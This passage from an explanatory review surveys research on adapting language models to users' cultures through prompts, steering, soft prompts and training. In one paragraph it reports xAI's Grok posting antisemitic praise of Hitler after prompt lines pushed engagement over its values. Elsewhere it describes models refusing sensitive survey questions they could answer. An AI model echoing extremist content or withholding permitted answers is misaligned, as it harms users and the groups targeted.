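In the most informative comparison, models chose between an answer that matched only the user's values and one that matched only their preferred style. The prompt didn't say which mattered more. On average, the models chose the style match 33 percentage points more often. They still favored style when the profile contained four statements about each, so the length of the value profile can't explain the bias.

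This comparison has no right answer, since some people would accept a view they don't share if it came in a warm tone. The models also chose between finished answers, which is easier than writing one. But the result suggests that when a developer describes both the values and the manner of their users, the model will match the manner more reliably. Stating which should take priority improved accuracy. Having the model reason before choosing added 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1 mini when the profile included values, but made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B.

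Models also take instructions from users, and these can conflict with the system prompt. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, built tests from the system prompts of real chatbot applications. They report that models often overlook relevant guardrails or handle conflicts between the system prompt and the user badly. Some conflicts can't be resolved in a way that satisfies both the developer and the user. For example, if the prompt says to respect religious mourning and the user asks for a brisk list of funeral tasks, a model that brings up prayer will annoy the user by following the developer's instruction.

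Adding more rules creates more chances to break one. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on short essays written under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. From 80 rules upwards, practically no essay followed all of them, whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message. The models could still have followed most of the rules, since a model that obeyed each one 95 per cent of the time would produce a perfect essay less than 2 per cent of the time with 80 rules. But the result is a problem for a developer who plans to list separate rules for dozens of cultures in a single prompt.

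Small differences in wording can matter as much as the number of rules. In Wang's experiments, the model ranked countries backwards on some questions until the prompt explained in words what the two ends of the answer scale meant, even though the information about each country stayed the same.

### Long conversations

Most tests of cultural prompts stop after one answer, but a conversation can go on for hours. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts to give seven models the personas of fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, then talked for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe, in others.

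The personas faded in both, and faster when the user had tasks to complete. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire also shifted from the character's traits towards those of the same model with no persona. A guardrail is meant to prevent this return to the model's defaults. The conversations all fitted within the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the prompt was available throughout. However, these conversations were longer than 99.99 per cent of the real chats in WildChat, and a vampire persona is harder to maintain than advice about religious users. Shorter conversations aren't necessarily safe, though. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds.

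One likely cause is dilution. These models use attention, a mechanism that gives every earlier token a weight in predicting the next one. If all tokens had equal weight, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t tokens of conversation would have a share of

P / (P + t)

If a model weighted all tokens equally, a 500-token system prompt would receive half the weight after 500 tokens of conversation and 5 per cent after 9,500. Trained models don't weight tokens equally, so this is only a baseline.

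In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small models two different openings, each followed by the same text, and measured how the difference in the models' internal activity changed as that text went on. Past the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the length of the shared text and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. Making the shared text ten times as long therefore reduced the difference to 20 to 28 per cent of its earlier size. The openings were passages of text, not instructions, so the rate for a real system prompt could differ.

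Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions, the direct influence of an opening falls towards zero as the text after it grows without limit. The proof holds the later text fixed, so it leaves out an important indirect influence. If a system prompt leads a model to mention prayer in its first reply, that reply stays in the conversation and can influence the next one.

The closest evidence on culture comes from *CulSTAR* (Zheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), though it is more ambiguous than it looks. *CulSTAR* simulated conversations of up to 20 turns with users from ten East and South-East Asian regions, who gradually revealed requirements such as taboos and ritual norms. Three untuned models of about 8 billion parameters respected a requirement in only 50 to 67 per cent of the turns where it applied. Only 14 to 31 per cent of requirements went five applicable turns without a violation.

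Much of what Zheng and colleagues call cultural drift may not be drift. If a model had a constant 67 per cent chance of respecting a requirement at each turn, independent of earlier lapses, it would respect only about 13 per cent of requirements in all five turns. Of the requirements the models broke, they were respecting 41 to 56 per cent again by the last turn where each applied. That looks more like unreliable use of the information than forgetting. The requirements came from the user, not a system prompt, but models could plausibly break a developer's instructions in the same way.

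Newer models still follow instructions less well as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models over 50 turns and found that they became worse at following even a single constraint set at the start. When users added or replaced constraints, accuracy fell by an average of 27 per cent between the first turn and the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, declined as well.

Behaviour that comes from training drifts too, so not all of this drift can be blamed on prompts. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a real coding session with thousands of steps and asked 23 models unrelated questions at various points in it. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language, but answer "Python" deep into the session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for keeping to the usual assistant manner, 17 of the 23 models dropped by at least 0.3, often by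 the first point tested in the session.

Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used no system prompt and found only slight drift in conversations about coding and writing, but much more in therapy-like ones where users worked through emotional problems. A model's behaviour is therefore likely to be less stable when a user talks at length about a bereavement.

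### Advice, stories and edits

A prompt can change the opinions a model states without changing much else that it writes. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models demographic personas. The personas shifted the models' answers to questionnaires about values and personality in ways that matched real differences between people. The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to everyday queries. Human raters had already linked these replies to particular values. The personas produced no such shift in the probabilities.

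It is usually obvious what a questionnaire item measures, and Song and colleagues found that models recognise this. A model can easily infer how a persona should answer an item about the importance of tradition, but not a question about a difficult mother-in-law. Their study didn't test free-form replies, and naming a user's country did make advice more collectivist in Jeripity Venkata's tests. Prompts can therefore affect advice, but a large shift in questionnaire answers doesn't guarantee that advice will change.

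A guardrail's effect may also depend on the length of the answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values that five families of small models favoured in quick decisions about moral dilemmas with those they favoured when writing five or more arguments about them. The two correlated only weakly, though the values in the longer answers were inferred from the order of the arguments, which is a rough method. Even so, a developer who tests a guardrail on short answers shouldn't assume that it also works for essays.

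Naming a nationality can change a story's surface details without changing its plot. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They then removed the words most closely tied to each nationality until a classifier could no longer tell the stories apart, which required removing only 9 to 17 per cent of the vocabulary. The remaining text shared more word sequences across nationalities than the original stories did, which suggests a common template. In the study's example, a boy returns extra change to a shop, and little varies except his name, his snack and the currency.

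A short children's story about honesty might reasonably have much the same plot anywhere, and the models were older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. However, the added words for 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, were on average offensive when checked against a database of stereotypes.

Cultural loss is harder to notice when a model edits, because the model removes expressions that the user wrote. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five open models edit texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. For example, "Kindly do the needful" became "Please complete the task". Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the loss of such phrases by 29 per cent.

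Most of that improvement probably came from something else. The 29 per cent is relative to a prompt that asked for more "professional" text. A third prompt, which asked only for better clarity and grammar, already reduced the loss by 19 per cent without mentioning culture. Compared with that one, the instruction to preserve cultural voice removed only a further 12 per cent of the loss. (The study's estimates of the total loss range from 10 to 53 per cent depending on how it counts, so only the comparisons between prompts are much use.)

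### Knowing which culture applies

The developer has to know which culture to name in the system prompt. A company with customers in one country can guess, but a hospital in London can't, because its patients come from many cultures. The alternative is to have the model infer each user's background from the conversation.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with units of measurement. Its test conversations contained hints about the user's country, such as a local shop or the format of a phone number, and ended with a question about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. From a single hint, the models named the user's country about 80 per cent of the time, and with two they were almost always right. They used that country's units much less often. Even when the user stated their country, most models did somewhat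 worse at using its units than at naming it.

Units are also a very easy test, since practically everyone in France uses Celsius. A grieving user's being French is much weaker evidence of whether they want to hear about God. A model that got much better at inferring nationality might just apply assumptions based on nationality to more people.

### A few lines with wide effects

Prompts can also change a model's behavior more than intended. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. In a public apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had restored some old instructions. These told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. According to xAI, they led Grok to put being engaging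 ahead of its core values and to echo extremist views from the surrounding posts.

By xAI's account, nobody asked for extremism. The lines mostly concerned tone, but they changed which values the model expressed. xAI also said that the underlying language model was not the cause. This is harder to accept, because a differently trained model might have responded to the same lines with nothing worse than rudeness. Outsiders have only the company's explanation of what happened.

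Developers who write cultural guardrails face a milder version of this risk. The instruction "Be respectful of tradition" could make a model more considerate towards religious users, but it could also change what the model tells a teenager who wants to leave an arranged engagement. Developers would miss that change if they tested the prompt only on the problem they wrote it to fix.

### The case for prompts

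The Grok incident also shows why developers like prompts. xAI could find the lines, read them and delete them. If the same behaviour had come from fine-tuning, nobody could have found it by reading the weights, and removing it might have meant going back to an earlier version of the model. Prompts are also quick to write, and a Catholic charity and a secular counselling service can share one model by giving it different prompts. *The American Ghost in the Machine* calls cultural prompting "a simple solution", and it is simple compared with pretraining a model for each culture.

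Several of the faults also respond to better prompting:

- **Naming values instead of groups.** *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that describing a person's values gave more accurate simulated survey answers than describing their age, education or nationality. Once the prompt contained the values, adding the nationality made only a modest difference.
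- **Spelling out the steps.** When Miao and colleagues told models to infer the user's background first and then answer accordingly, the models' choice of units became about as accurate as their guesses about the country. Larger models benefited most.
- **Reminders.** Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that restated how the assistant should behave, and nearly all the models they measured returned to their usual manner. Their control experiments suggest that the interruption itself did much of the work, so the wording of the reminder may not matter much.
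- **Keeping a record.** Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a running list of the user's cultural requirements, along with brief training in how to use it. In English, the share of requirements that survived five turns rose from 22 to 50 per cent.

Training can make models better at following system prompts. Mu and colleagues improved performance considerably by fine-tuning on realistic examples, and the reasoning models they tested in early 2025 had also improved, though unevenly. Much of the evidence that prompts fall short comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger or newer models may well handle changes in wording, conflicting instructions and long conversations better. But even if a model followed prompts perfectly, an instruction to "respect our users' values" wouldn't specify what to do when those users disagree.

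No theorem proves that a system prompt can't work. Xiang's comes closest, but it concerns text that grows without limit, and its bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths the study measured. It also doesn't cover the case where a developer repeats the prompt every few turns. The limits are empirical, so developers have to measure them again for each new model, using the kind of writing its users ask for and conversations as long as theirs.

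## Can a model be steered without retraining by means stronger than a prompt?

When a cultural prompt falls short, either the model lacks the knowledge or the prompt doesn't bring it out. Stronger methods that don't change the weights can help show which is the case.

Veselovsky and colleagues give an example of a model not using what it knows. Pumpkins are mostly green in Japan, but GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. They then tested seven models on two-option questions about names, cities and customs. Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher when an English prompt stated where the user lived than when the language of the question was the only hint. The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the 27B version. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish, greatly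 reduced the gap.

But naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to bring out a culture without relying on words or changing the models' weights.

### Adding a direction while the model writes

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. To find a direction for Turkey, researchers run the same questions through the model with and without the sentence "I live in Turkey", and subtract the average activations without the sentence from the average with it. The result, v, is the steering vector. While the model writes, they add a multiple of it to the activations h:

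h′ = h + αv

A strength α of zero changes nothing, and a negative α pushes the activations the opposite way. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) with the sentence and (1, 2) without it, their difference, v, would be (2, −1). With α at 0.5, adding αv would change activations of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5), even if the prompt didn't mention Turkey.

Veselovsky and colleagues tested steering vectors on Gemma 2 9B. On questions about cities, the model picked the local option 43 per cent of the time with no country named, up to 80 per cent with steering, and 100 per cent when the prompt named the country. Across their four sets of questions, the best steering vector achieved about 30 to 65 per cent of the gain from naming the country. A vector built only from questions about people's names worked about as well on the other sets, so it seems to capture something more general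 than names.

Steering did better on stories. The average similarity score between a model's stories was 0.33 with no country named, 0.37 with the country named and 0.34 with steering. A language model acting as judge also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than those from the prompt.

### Stories for 22 countries

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, published in March 2026, compared steering with prompting on a larger scale. Its vectors came from about 4,300 statements about 22 countries, and GPT-4.1 wrote roughly half of the statements. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as thousands of separate features, and kept the features that best distinguished the countries. Some are easy to interpret, such as one that responds to olives and olive oil and is active for Greece, Italy,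 Spain and Turkey. The features most distinctive of Russia mainly concern sanctions and international relations, so steering towards Russia may produce more text about geopolitics than about daily life.

The models wrote recipes, stories, jokes and explanations, and steering was compared with a prompt that included a sentence such as "I am from Thailand". Two language models judged which of two texts was more faithful to the culture and which used rarer cultural material, and a disagreement between them counted as a tie. With Gemma 2 9B, steering without naming the country beat this prompt in 48 per cent of comparisons on faithfulness and lost in 24 per cent. On rarity, it won 53 per cent and lost 17 per cent. Steering combined with the prompt beat the prompt alone in 55 per cent of comparisons on faithfulness and 59 per cent on rarity.

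The benefit varied by country. For Thailand, steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost three. For Egypt it won five and lost 11, and for Israel it won five and lost 10. When the prompt also named the country, steering won 13 and lost five for Egypt, and won nine and lost six for Israel. The researchers suggest that the Egypt and Israel vectors carry relevant material but don't identify the country, though they haven't established why. Perhaps the vector for Egypt mostly represents the Middle East in general.

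The win rates probably overstate steering's advantage over prompting. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength that outscored the prompt and kept the text fluent, but they didn't tune the prompt in the same way. They also told the judges to reward local colour, which users don't always want. For example, one writing task was to explain gravity without jargon, and a Thai user might not want a specifically Thai explanation.

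Still, the steered texts included less familiar customs that an ordinary prompt had not elicited. A steering vector has little room for facts, so these customs probably came from the model's weights.

### Values that move together

A story full of local food doesn't show that a model has taken on local values. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to steer the values themselves. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into 600 dilemmas about families, workplaces and the law. One is whether to support an employer's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They needed no judge, because they converted the probabilities a model gave to the two options into a position on the map and measured its distance from the target country's position in the WVS.

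The dilemmas are an imperfect substitute for the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their survey answers were significantly related to their dilemma choices for only six of the ten values, and for trust the relationship was the opposite of what would be expected.

Dang and colleagues tested three small open models on Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They compared a sentence naming the country, a longer profile stating the country's typical answer to each of the ten questions, and the profile combined with steering. The table shows the distances from India's position.

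| Model | No country named | Country named | Survey profile | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |

Across the four countries, naming the country brought a clear improvement in only one of 12 combinations of model and country, while the profile with steering did so in 11. The exception was Gemma with Denmark, where the profile alone got closer (1.19) than the profile with steering (1.63).

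These results show that researchers can control a model's position, but they provide little evidence about whether the model has learned about India. The vectors pointed towards secular or self-expressive choices in general and contained no information about any country. The researchers then used a separate set of dilemmas to pick the strength that brought the model closest to the country's known position, which came from survey data rather than from the model.

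The control was also imprecise. Ideally, a vector for one axis would leave the other alone. Dang and colleagues measured the side effect with an entanglement ratio:

E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|

With steering alone, E was between 0.72 and 0.81 for the three models, so steering that moved a model one unit along the secular axis also moved it about three-quarters of a unit along the self-expression axis. Adding the survey profile lowered E to between 0.53 and 0.74.

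The two axes also correlate in human data, at 0.47 across countries, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this. The link looks tighter in the models. If both axes are measured in standard deviations, a correlation of 0.47 means that a country one unit more secular is on average only 0.47 units more self-expressive, and individual countries vary widely around that average. Steering a model to match a population that is secular but puts security first would be hard with a single vector.

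A second vector could in principle cancel the side effect. If each vector moved the other axis by 0.75 units for every unit it moved its own, shifting one axis by one unit without moving the other would take 2.3 units of the first vector and 1.7 units of the second in reverse. But raising α beyond about 0.5 or 0.6 had no further effect, so steering with vectors that large may not work.

The profile and steering together also lowered accuracy on 1,000 general exam questions, from 61 to 54 per cent for Gemma and from 73 to 70 per cent for Qwen. Llama, which had been the hardest to influence, lost one point.

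### Prompts made of numbers

A model converts each token of a written prompt into a fixed list of numbers. A soft prompt instead supplies optimised lists directly, and these needn't match any word in the vocabulary. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) made soft prompts of ten "virtual tokens" for Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India, and tested them on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

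The researchers tuned the prompts on Hofstede's survey, which gives a score only after the model has answered every question. The usual training methods need feedback on each answer, so they used a form of trial and error called differential evolution. It starts with seven candidate prompts and has the model complete the survey with each one. For up to 50 rounds, it then mixes and alters the candidates, favouring those that bring the model closest to the country's published scores. A run took about a day on average on one high-end graphics processor.

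The tuned prompts got closer to the published scores in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. For Llama 3.1 8B and the United States, the average error fell from 21.9 points per dimension to 2.9. However, the prompts had been tuned to match these scores. On WVS measures, which were not used in the tuning, an ordinary prompt with written examples of the culture had a lower error than the tuned prompts in nine of the 16 combinations, including all four for Saudi Arabia.

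By majority vote, three OpenAI models also preferred the tuned model's answers to the untuned model's in most comparisons. But a model can score well on the survey and still give poor replies. When Masoud and colleagues tried 15 settings for China, the one with the best Hofstede score got 10 out of 100 from the judges, while the others got between 62 and 80. The survey scoring counted any answer that didn't fit the scale as neutral, which may have made a damaged model look moderate. Soft prompts also aren't human-readable, so researchers can't read them to see what went wrong.

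Steering raised the accuracy of the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, from 18 to 47 per cent on a test of facts about China. Masoud and colleagues attribute such gains to drawing out knowledge the model already had, since its weights were the same. But some of the gain could come from answering in the right format, and the larger models' scores hardly changed.

### A panel of simulated citizens

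The DISCA method needs no access to activations. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, represent a country by four personas built from WVS data: a young, a middle-aged and an older citizen, plus a national average. For a choice between options A and B, the model gives each option a score, z, before it answers. DISCA records the gap under each persona,

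δᵢ = z_B − z_A

and averages the four. It blends this average with the gap from a prompt that has no persona, then adds a small correction, which it shrinks when two independent calculations of it disagree. After the first 50 decisions for a country, it also pulls each new decision towards the running average of the earlier ones.

The main test used crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. Each country's target was a set of six numbers based on human answers, such as how often people spared the young over the old. Misalignment was the distance between these six numbers and the model's, so the test needed no AI judge. Across 20 countries, DISCA cut misalignment by 10 to 24 per cent on six of seven open models and by 3 per cent on the smallest.

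On Microsoft's Phi-4, misalignment fell from 0.454 to 0.346. A prompt describing the country's values barely helped (0.452), and activation steering did only slightly better (0.430). The next-best method prompted the model with six personas and combined their answers (0.364), so combining several prompts achieved most of the gain.

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested the components of their method and found that the personas and the running average accounted for nearly all of its effect. Removing the small correction slightly improved the results. Relying on the running average is odd because it pools dilemmas about different attributes, such as age, gender and fitness. By the last of the 310 dilemmas, the average has 93 per cent of the weight, so the decision depends far more on earlier dilemmas than on the current one.

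They also gave DISCA the wrong country's personas. With Qwen2.5-7B, this increased misalignment by at most 0.003, less than a twentieth of DISCA's total gain on that model, so most of the gain depended little on which country the personas came from. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the increase was larger, about 0.02.

A more likely explanation is that DISCA makes the model less extreme, which the researchers acknowledge improves scores on their measure. Suppose a model spares the larger group 98 per cent of the time, while people in one country do so 75 per cent of the time and people in another 80 per cent. Lowering the model's rate to 85 per cent brings it closer to both countries without using any information about either.

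### Hidden or missing?

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of failure more directly in *The Alignment Veto*. They asked 26 models to answer 29 sensitive survey questions on behalf of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. On 11 questions, the models often refused but were fairly accurate when they did answer, which suggests that training had taught them to withhold values they could represent. On nine, many of them about gender equality, the models answered readily but got the country's values wrong. The other nine needed no remedy. The researchers found that rewording the prompt could partly correct the first kind of failure but not the second, which they expect only new training data to fix.

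Other studies also find that models can have cultural knowledge they don't use. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) examined 18 open models and describes cases where a classifier could detect the right mythological figure in a model's activations but the model didn't name it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B sometimes recognised a taboo and broke it anyway. *CultureScope* (2025), however, tested models on Spanish and Chinese culture and found that extra reasoning did not reliably make up for missing knowledge.

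For customs, names and other facts about well-documented countries, models seem to have most of the knowledge but often fail to use it unprompted. Some knowledge is still missing. Even with the country named, Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong one of two answers on 14 per cent of the questions Veselovsky and colleagues took from an established cultural test. For values, the evidence points more towards missing or mistaken knowledge. The methods that moved models furthest on value surveys, soft prompts and steering with a tuned strength, both used the country's real scores to set the target, and DISCA worked nearly as well on one model with the wrong country's personas.

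Most developers couldn't use these methods on a commercial model. Steering and soft prompts require direct access to the model's internal numbers, which in practice limits them to open models or the company's own engineers. DISCA requires a score for every answer option, which interfaces that return only text don't always provide. DISCA also can't generate text, so to apply it to free-form writing, Dao-Sy and colleagues had the model write five passages and used the personas to choose among them. A view missing from all five passages could not appear in the result.

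## What does training on a population's own answers gain, and what does it lose?

A developer who has a population's survey answers can quote them in a prompt, as Choenni and Shutova did, or use them as training data. Training changes the answers the model associates with that population. The prompt must still say which group the model is answering for, because one model usually serves many groups.

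### Subgroups in Singapore

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches within a single country. They sorted the WVS answers of 2,012 people in Singapore into 98 subgroups, such as Chinese Buddhists, using sex, age group, ethnicity and religion, singly and in pairs. For each of 214 questions, the model had to give the subgroup's most common answer.

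The subgroups differed a lot on some questions. Asked how worried they were about a war involving their country, women over 35 most often answered "very much", while men of every age most often answered "not much". The subgroups differed most on questions about religion and least on questions about social trust. On 49 of the 214 questions, every subgroup had the same most common answer.

Tan and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer as a typical Singaporean from a given subgroup, and it was right 57.4 per cent of the time. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train seven open models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, on 50 of the subgroups and tested them on the other 48. Average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 62.4 per cent. Sailor2-8B improved most, from 35.6 to 72.0 per cent, while Phi-4-mini gained only three percentage points.

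The 48 test subgroups were new combinations of groups the model had already trained on. For example, a model tested on Chinese Buddhists had already trained on the answers of Chinese people and of Buddhists to the same 214 questions. All the answers came from the same 2,012 people. A model could therefore do quite well by learning the usual Singaporean answer to each question and ignoring the subgroup. The experiment also can't show whether training on some questions teaches a model what Singaporeans think about others.

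The gains mostly disappeared when the models had to write. Tan and colleagues asked for conversational answers to value questions and had another model compare them with GPT-4.1's. After training, the small models won on fit with the subgroup's values only 2.2 percentage points more often on average, and several of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Sailor2-8B was well ahead of GPT-4.1 at picking numerical answers, but its overall win rate in writing was about 25 per cent, up from 22 per cent before training.

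Tan and colleagues also checked how evenly the models served the subgroups. On average, the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served subgroups narrowed from 24 to 18 per cent of the best subgroup's accuracy. But on a measure that also counts how far off each wrong answer is, the gap widened from 28 to 34 per cent of the largest error.

That widening is less alarming than it sounds, because training reduced the average error for every subgroup defined by age and ethnicity. The largest error, which was for Malays aged 55 to 64 both before and after training, fell from 0.313 to 0.215, and the smallest fell from 0.232 to 0.145. The difference between them therefore shrank slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070, and grew only as a share of the errors, which had become smaller. The model improved for older Malays, but less than for most groups.

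Training a model on the groups it matches worst can shift the worst mismatch to other groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, gave the Polish model Bielik-11B extra training on the five demographic groups whose answers it matched worst. All five improved, and the mismatch fell by 16.8 per cent. But after training, the five worst-matched groups were all elderly Chinese people instead of Americans. The test used only one question, on the importance of God, so it shows that this shift can happen but not how often.

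### Where a prompt does better

Singapore's small trained models were compared with a different, larger model that was prompted instead. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by prompting and training the same models for the same tasks. Llama-3.1-8B classified messages in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish, for example as hate speech, stereotypes or spam. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether statements about life in China, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Turkey were true.

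The prompt was the "anthropological" one that AlKhamissi and colleagues had proposed. The researchers compared it with three kinds of training:

- **Survey answers.** The model imitates a country's answers to 50 WVS questions.
- **CultureLLM.** This method, which Cheng Li and colleagues published in 2024, starts from the same survey answers and generates variants with similar meanings, to give about 1,000 examples per culture.
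- **CultureManager.** In the researchers' own method, GPT-4o searches the web for material about a culture and uses it to write practice examples in the format of the task. Each culture gets its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. The model guesses which culture a message comes from and switches on the matching adapter.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of target cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Each is an average over the five languages or countries, and a perfect score is 100.

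| Method | Classifying messages (Llama-3.1-8B) | Judging statements (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.3 | 42.2 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 31.6 |
| Survey answers, one culture at a time | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| Survey answers, all five together | 39.9 | 49.8 |
| CultureLLM, one culture at a time | 47.9 | 53.1 |
| CultureLLM, all five together | 50.2 | 54.0 |
| CultureManager | 54.9 | 60.0 |

The prompt beat training on a culture's survey answers at classifying messages in all five languages. For judging statements, the prompt made the model worse for four of the five countries, while training on survey answers improved it for four. The two tasks used different models, so either the task or the model could explain the reversal.

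Survey answers unsurprisingly did little for the first task, since learning how important family is to Spaniards is poor preparation for spotting a stereotype in a Spanish news comment. CultureManager's lead probably comes partly from training on examples in the same format as the test. One of its biggest improvements was in detecting Chinese spam, where its score rose from 43 to 64, and recognising spam has little to do with cultural values.

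Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built separate adapters because they expected cultures to interfere with one another. A model that learns to answer a question with "agree" for one country and "disagree" for another might mix them up. Their averages only weakly support this. Training on all five cultures together lowered the score in one of the table's four comparisons and raised it in the other three. Removing the separate adapters from CultureManager lowered scores more, perhaps because its examples also came from different tasks.

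The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. On Arabic, the larger model scored 65.1 with no help, 67.2 with the prompt and 63.3 after training on survey answers. On Bengali, it scored 33.0 with no help, 18.2 with the prompt and 37.2 after training. It's plausible that prompts work best where a model has already learned a lot about a culture and training works best where it hasn't, but two languages are too few to establish a rule.

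### Rewards based on a country's norms

Unlike SFT, preference optimisation can reward any response that fits a population's values, even if nobody has written an example of it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, built such a reward from the World Values Survey. They chose 62 questions on which countries' most common answers differ and rewrote each of those answers as a norm. One norm for Iraq is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

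Qwen2.5-3B then answered 500 questions for each of nine countries, and GPT-4o mini compared every answer with the relevant norms. An answer earned 1 point if it supported at least one norm, lost 1 point if it contradicted any, and got zero if it was evasive or unrelated. GRPO then used these scores to train the model, favouring answers that scored above their group's average. A person checked 101 of GPT-4o mini's judgements about Chinese norms and found 81 per cent correct.

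The main test measured how closely the model's distribution of answers to WVS questions resembled each country's, with 100 for a perfect match. The averages across the nine countries were:

| Method | Separate model for each country | One model for all nine |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.9 | 79.5 |
| CultureRL | 79.5 | 82.8 |

Choenni and Shutova's prompting method raised the untuned model's score from 72.5 to 75.1, about a quarter of the best method's gain. On a separate set of content moderation tasks, the same prompts lowered the score for all nine countries, from an average of 41 to 32, while CultureRL raised the average to 48. A model with 3 billion parameters may be poor at using examples in a prompt, so a larger one could narrow the difference.

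Both training methods also did better on the survey measure when one model learned about all nine countries. This is further evidence that cultures don't generally interfere with one another during training. Perhaps the model learned more from the extra data about how people answer surveys, which helps for every country.

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare free-form answers from CultureRL and SFT models, and it chose CultureRL's for most countries. But they showed GPT-4o the country's norms first, so the comparison used much the same standard as the reward.

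In one of their examples, a user asks whether someone who has cut off their family should still have to pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The SFT model for Iraq answers that the question is complex and lists things to consider. The CultureRL model answers that they should, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The second answer is closer to what most Iraqis said in the survey, but it could be terrible for an Iraqi who has escaped a violent home. This standard encourages the second kind of answer because the norms contain only the most common answers, and a reply that also made the case for a less common view would risk losing a point.

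### Rewards based on people's choices

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used people's choices between chatbot replies instead of their survey answers. It trained a reward model for each of seven countries (Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) on the choices of PRISM participants there. A developer could then train a chatbot with the reward model for the country it will serve.

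Many of a country's recorded choices are ones that almost anybody would make, such as preferring a helpful reply to a useless one. To find the others, Oh and colleagues used a general reward model as a reference. Their method, SCPO, keeps mainly those pairs in which the general model scored the reply the person rejected above the one they chose. It then gives each pair a weight:

w = min(1, exp((r₊ − r₋)/β))

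Here r₊ and r₋ are the general model's scores for the chosen and rejected replies, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. When β is 1, a pair where the rejected reply scored 1 point higher gets a weight of 0.37, and one where it scored 3 points higher gets 0.05.

The researchers tested how often each reward model predicted the choices of people who weren't in the training data. The general version of a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project was right 58.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62.1 per cent for a version fine-tuned on all of a country's pairs and 63.4 per cent for the best SCPO version. Mexico had the largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning, from 60.9 to 67.7 per cent. Selecting pairs with SCPO also worked better than selecting the same number at random.

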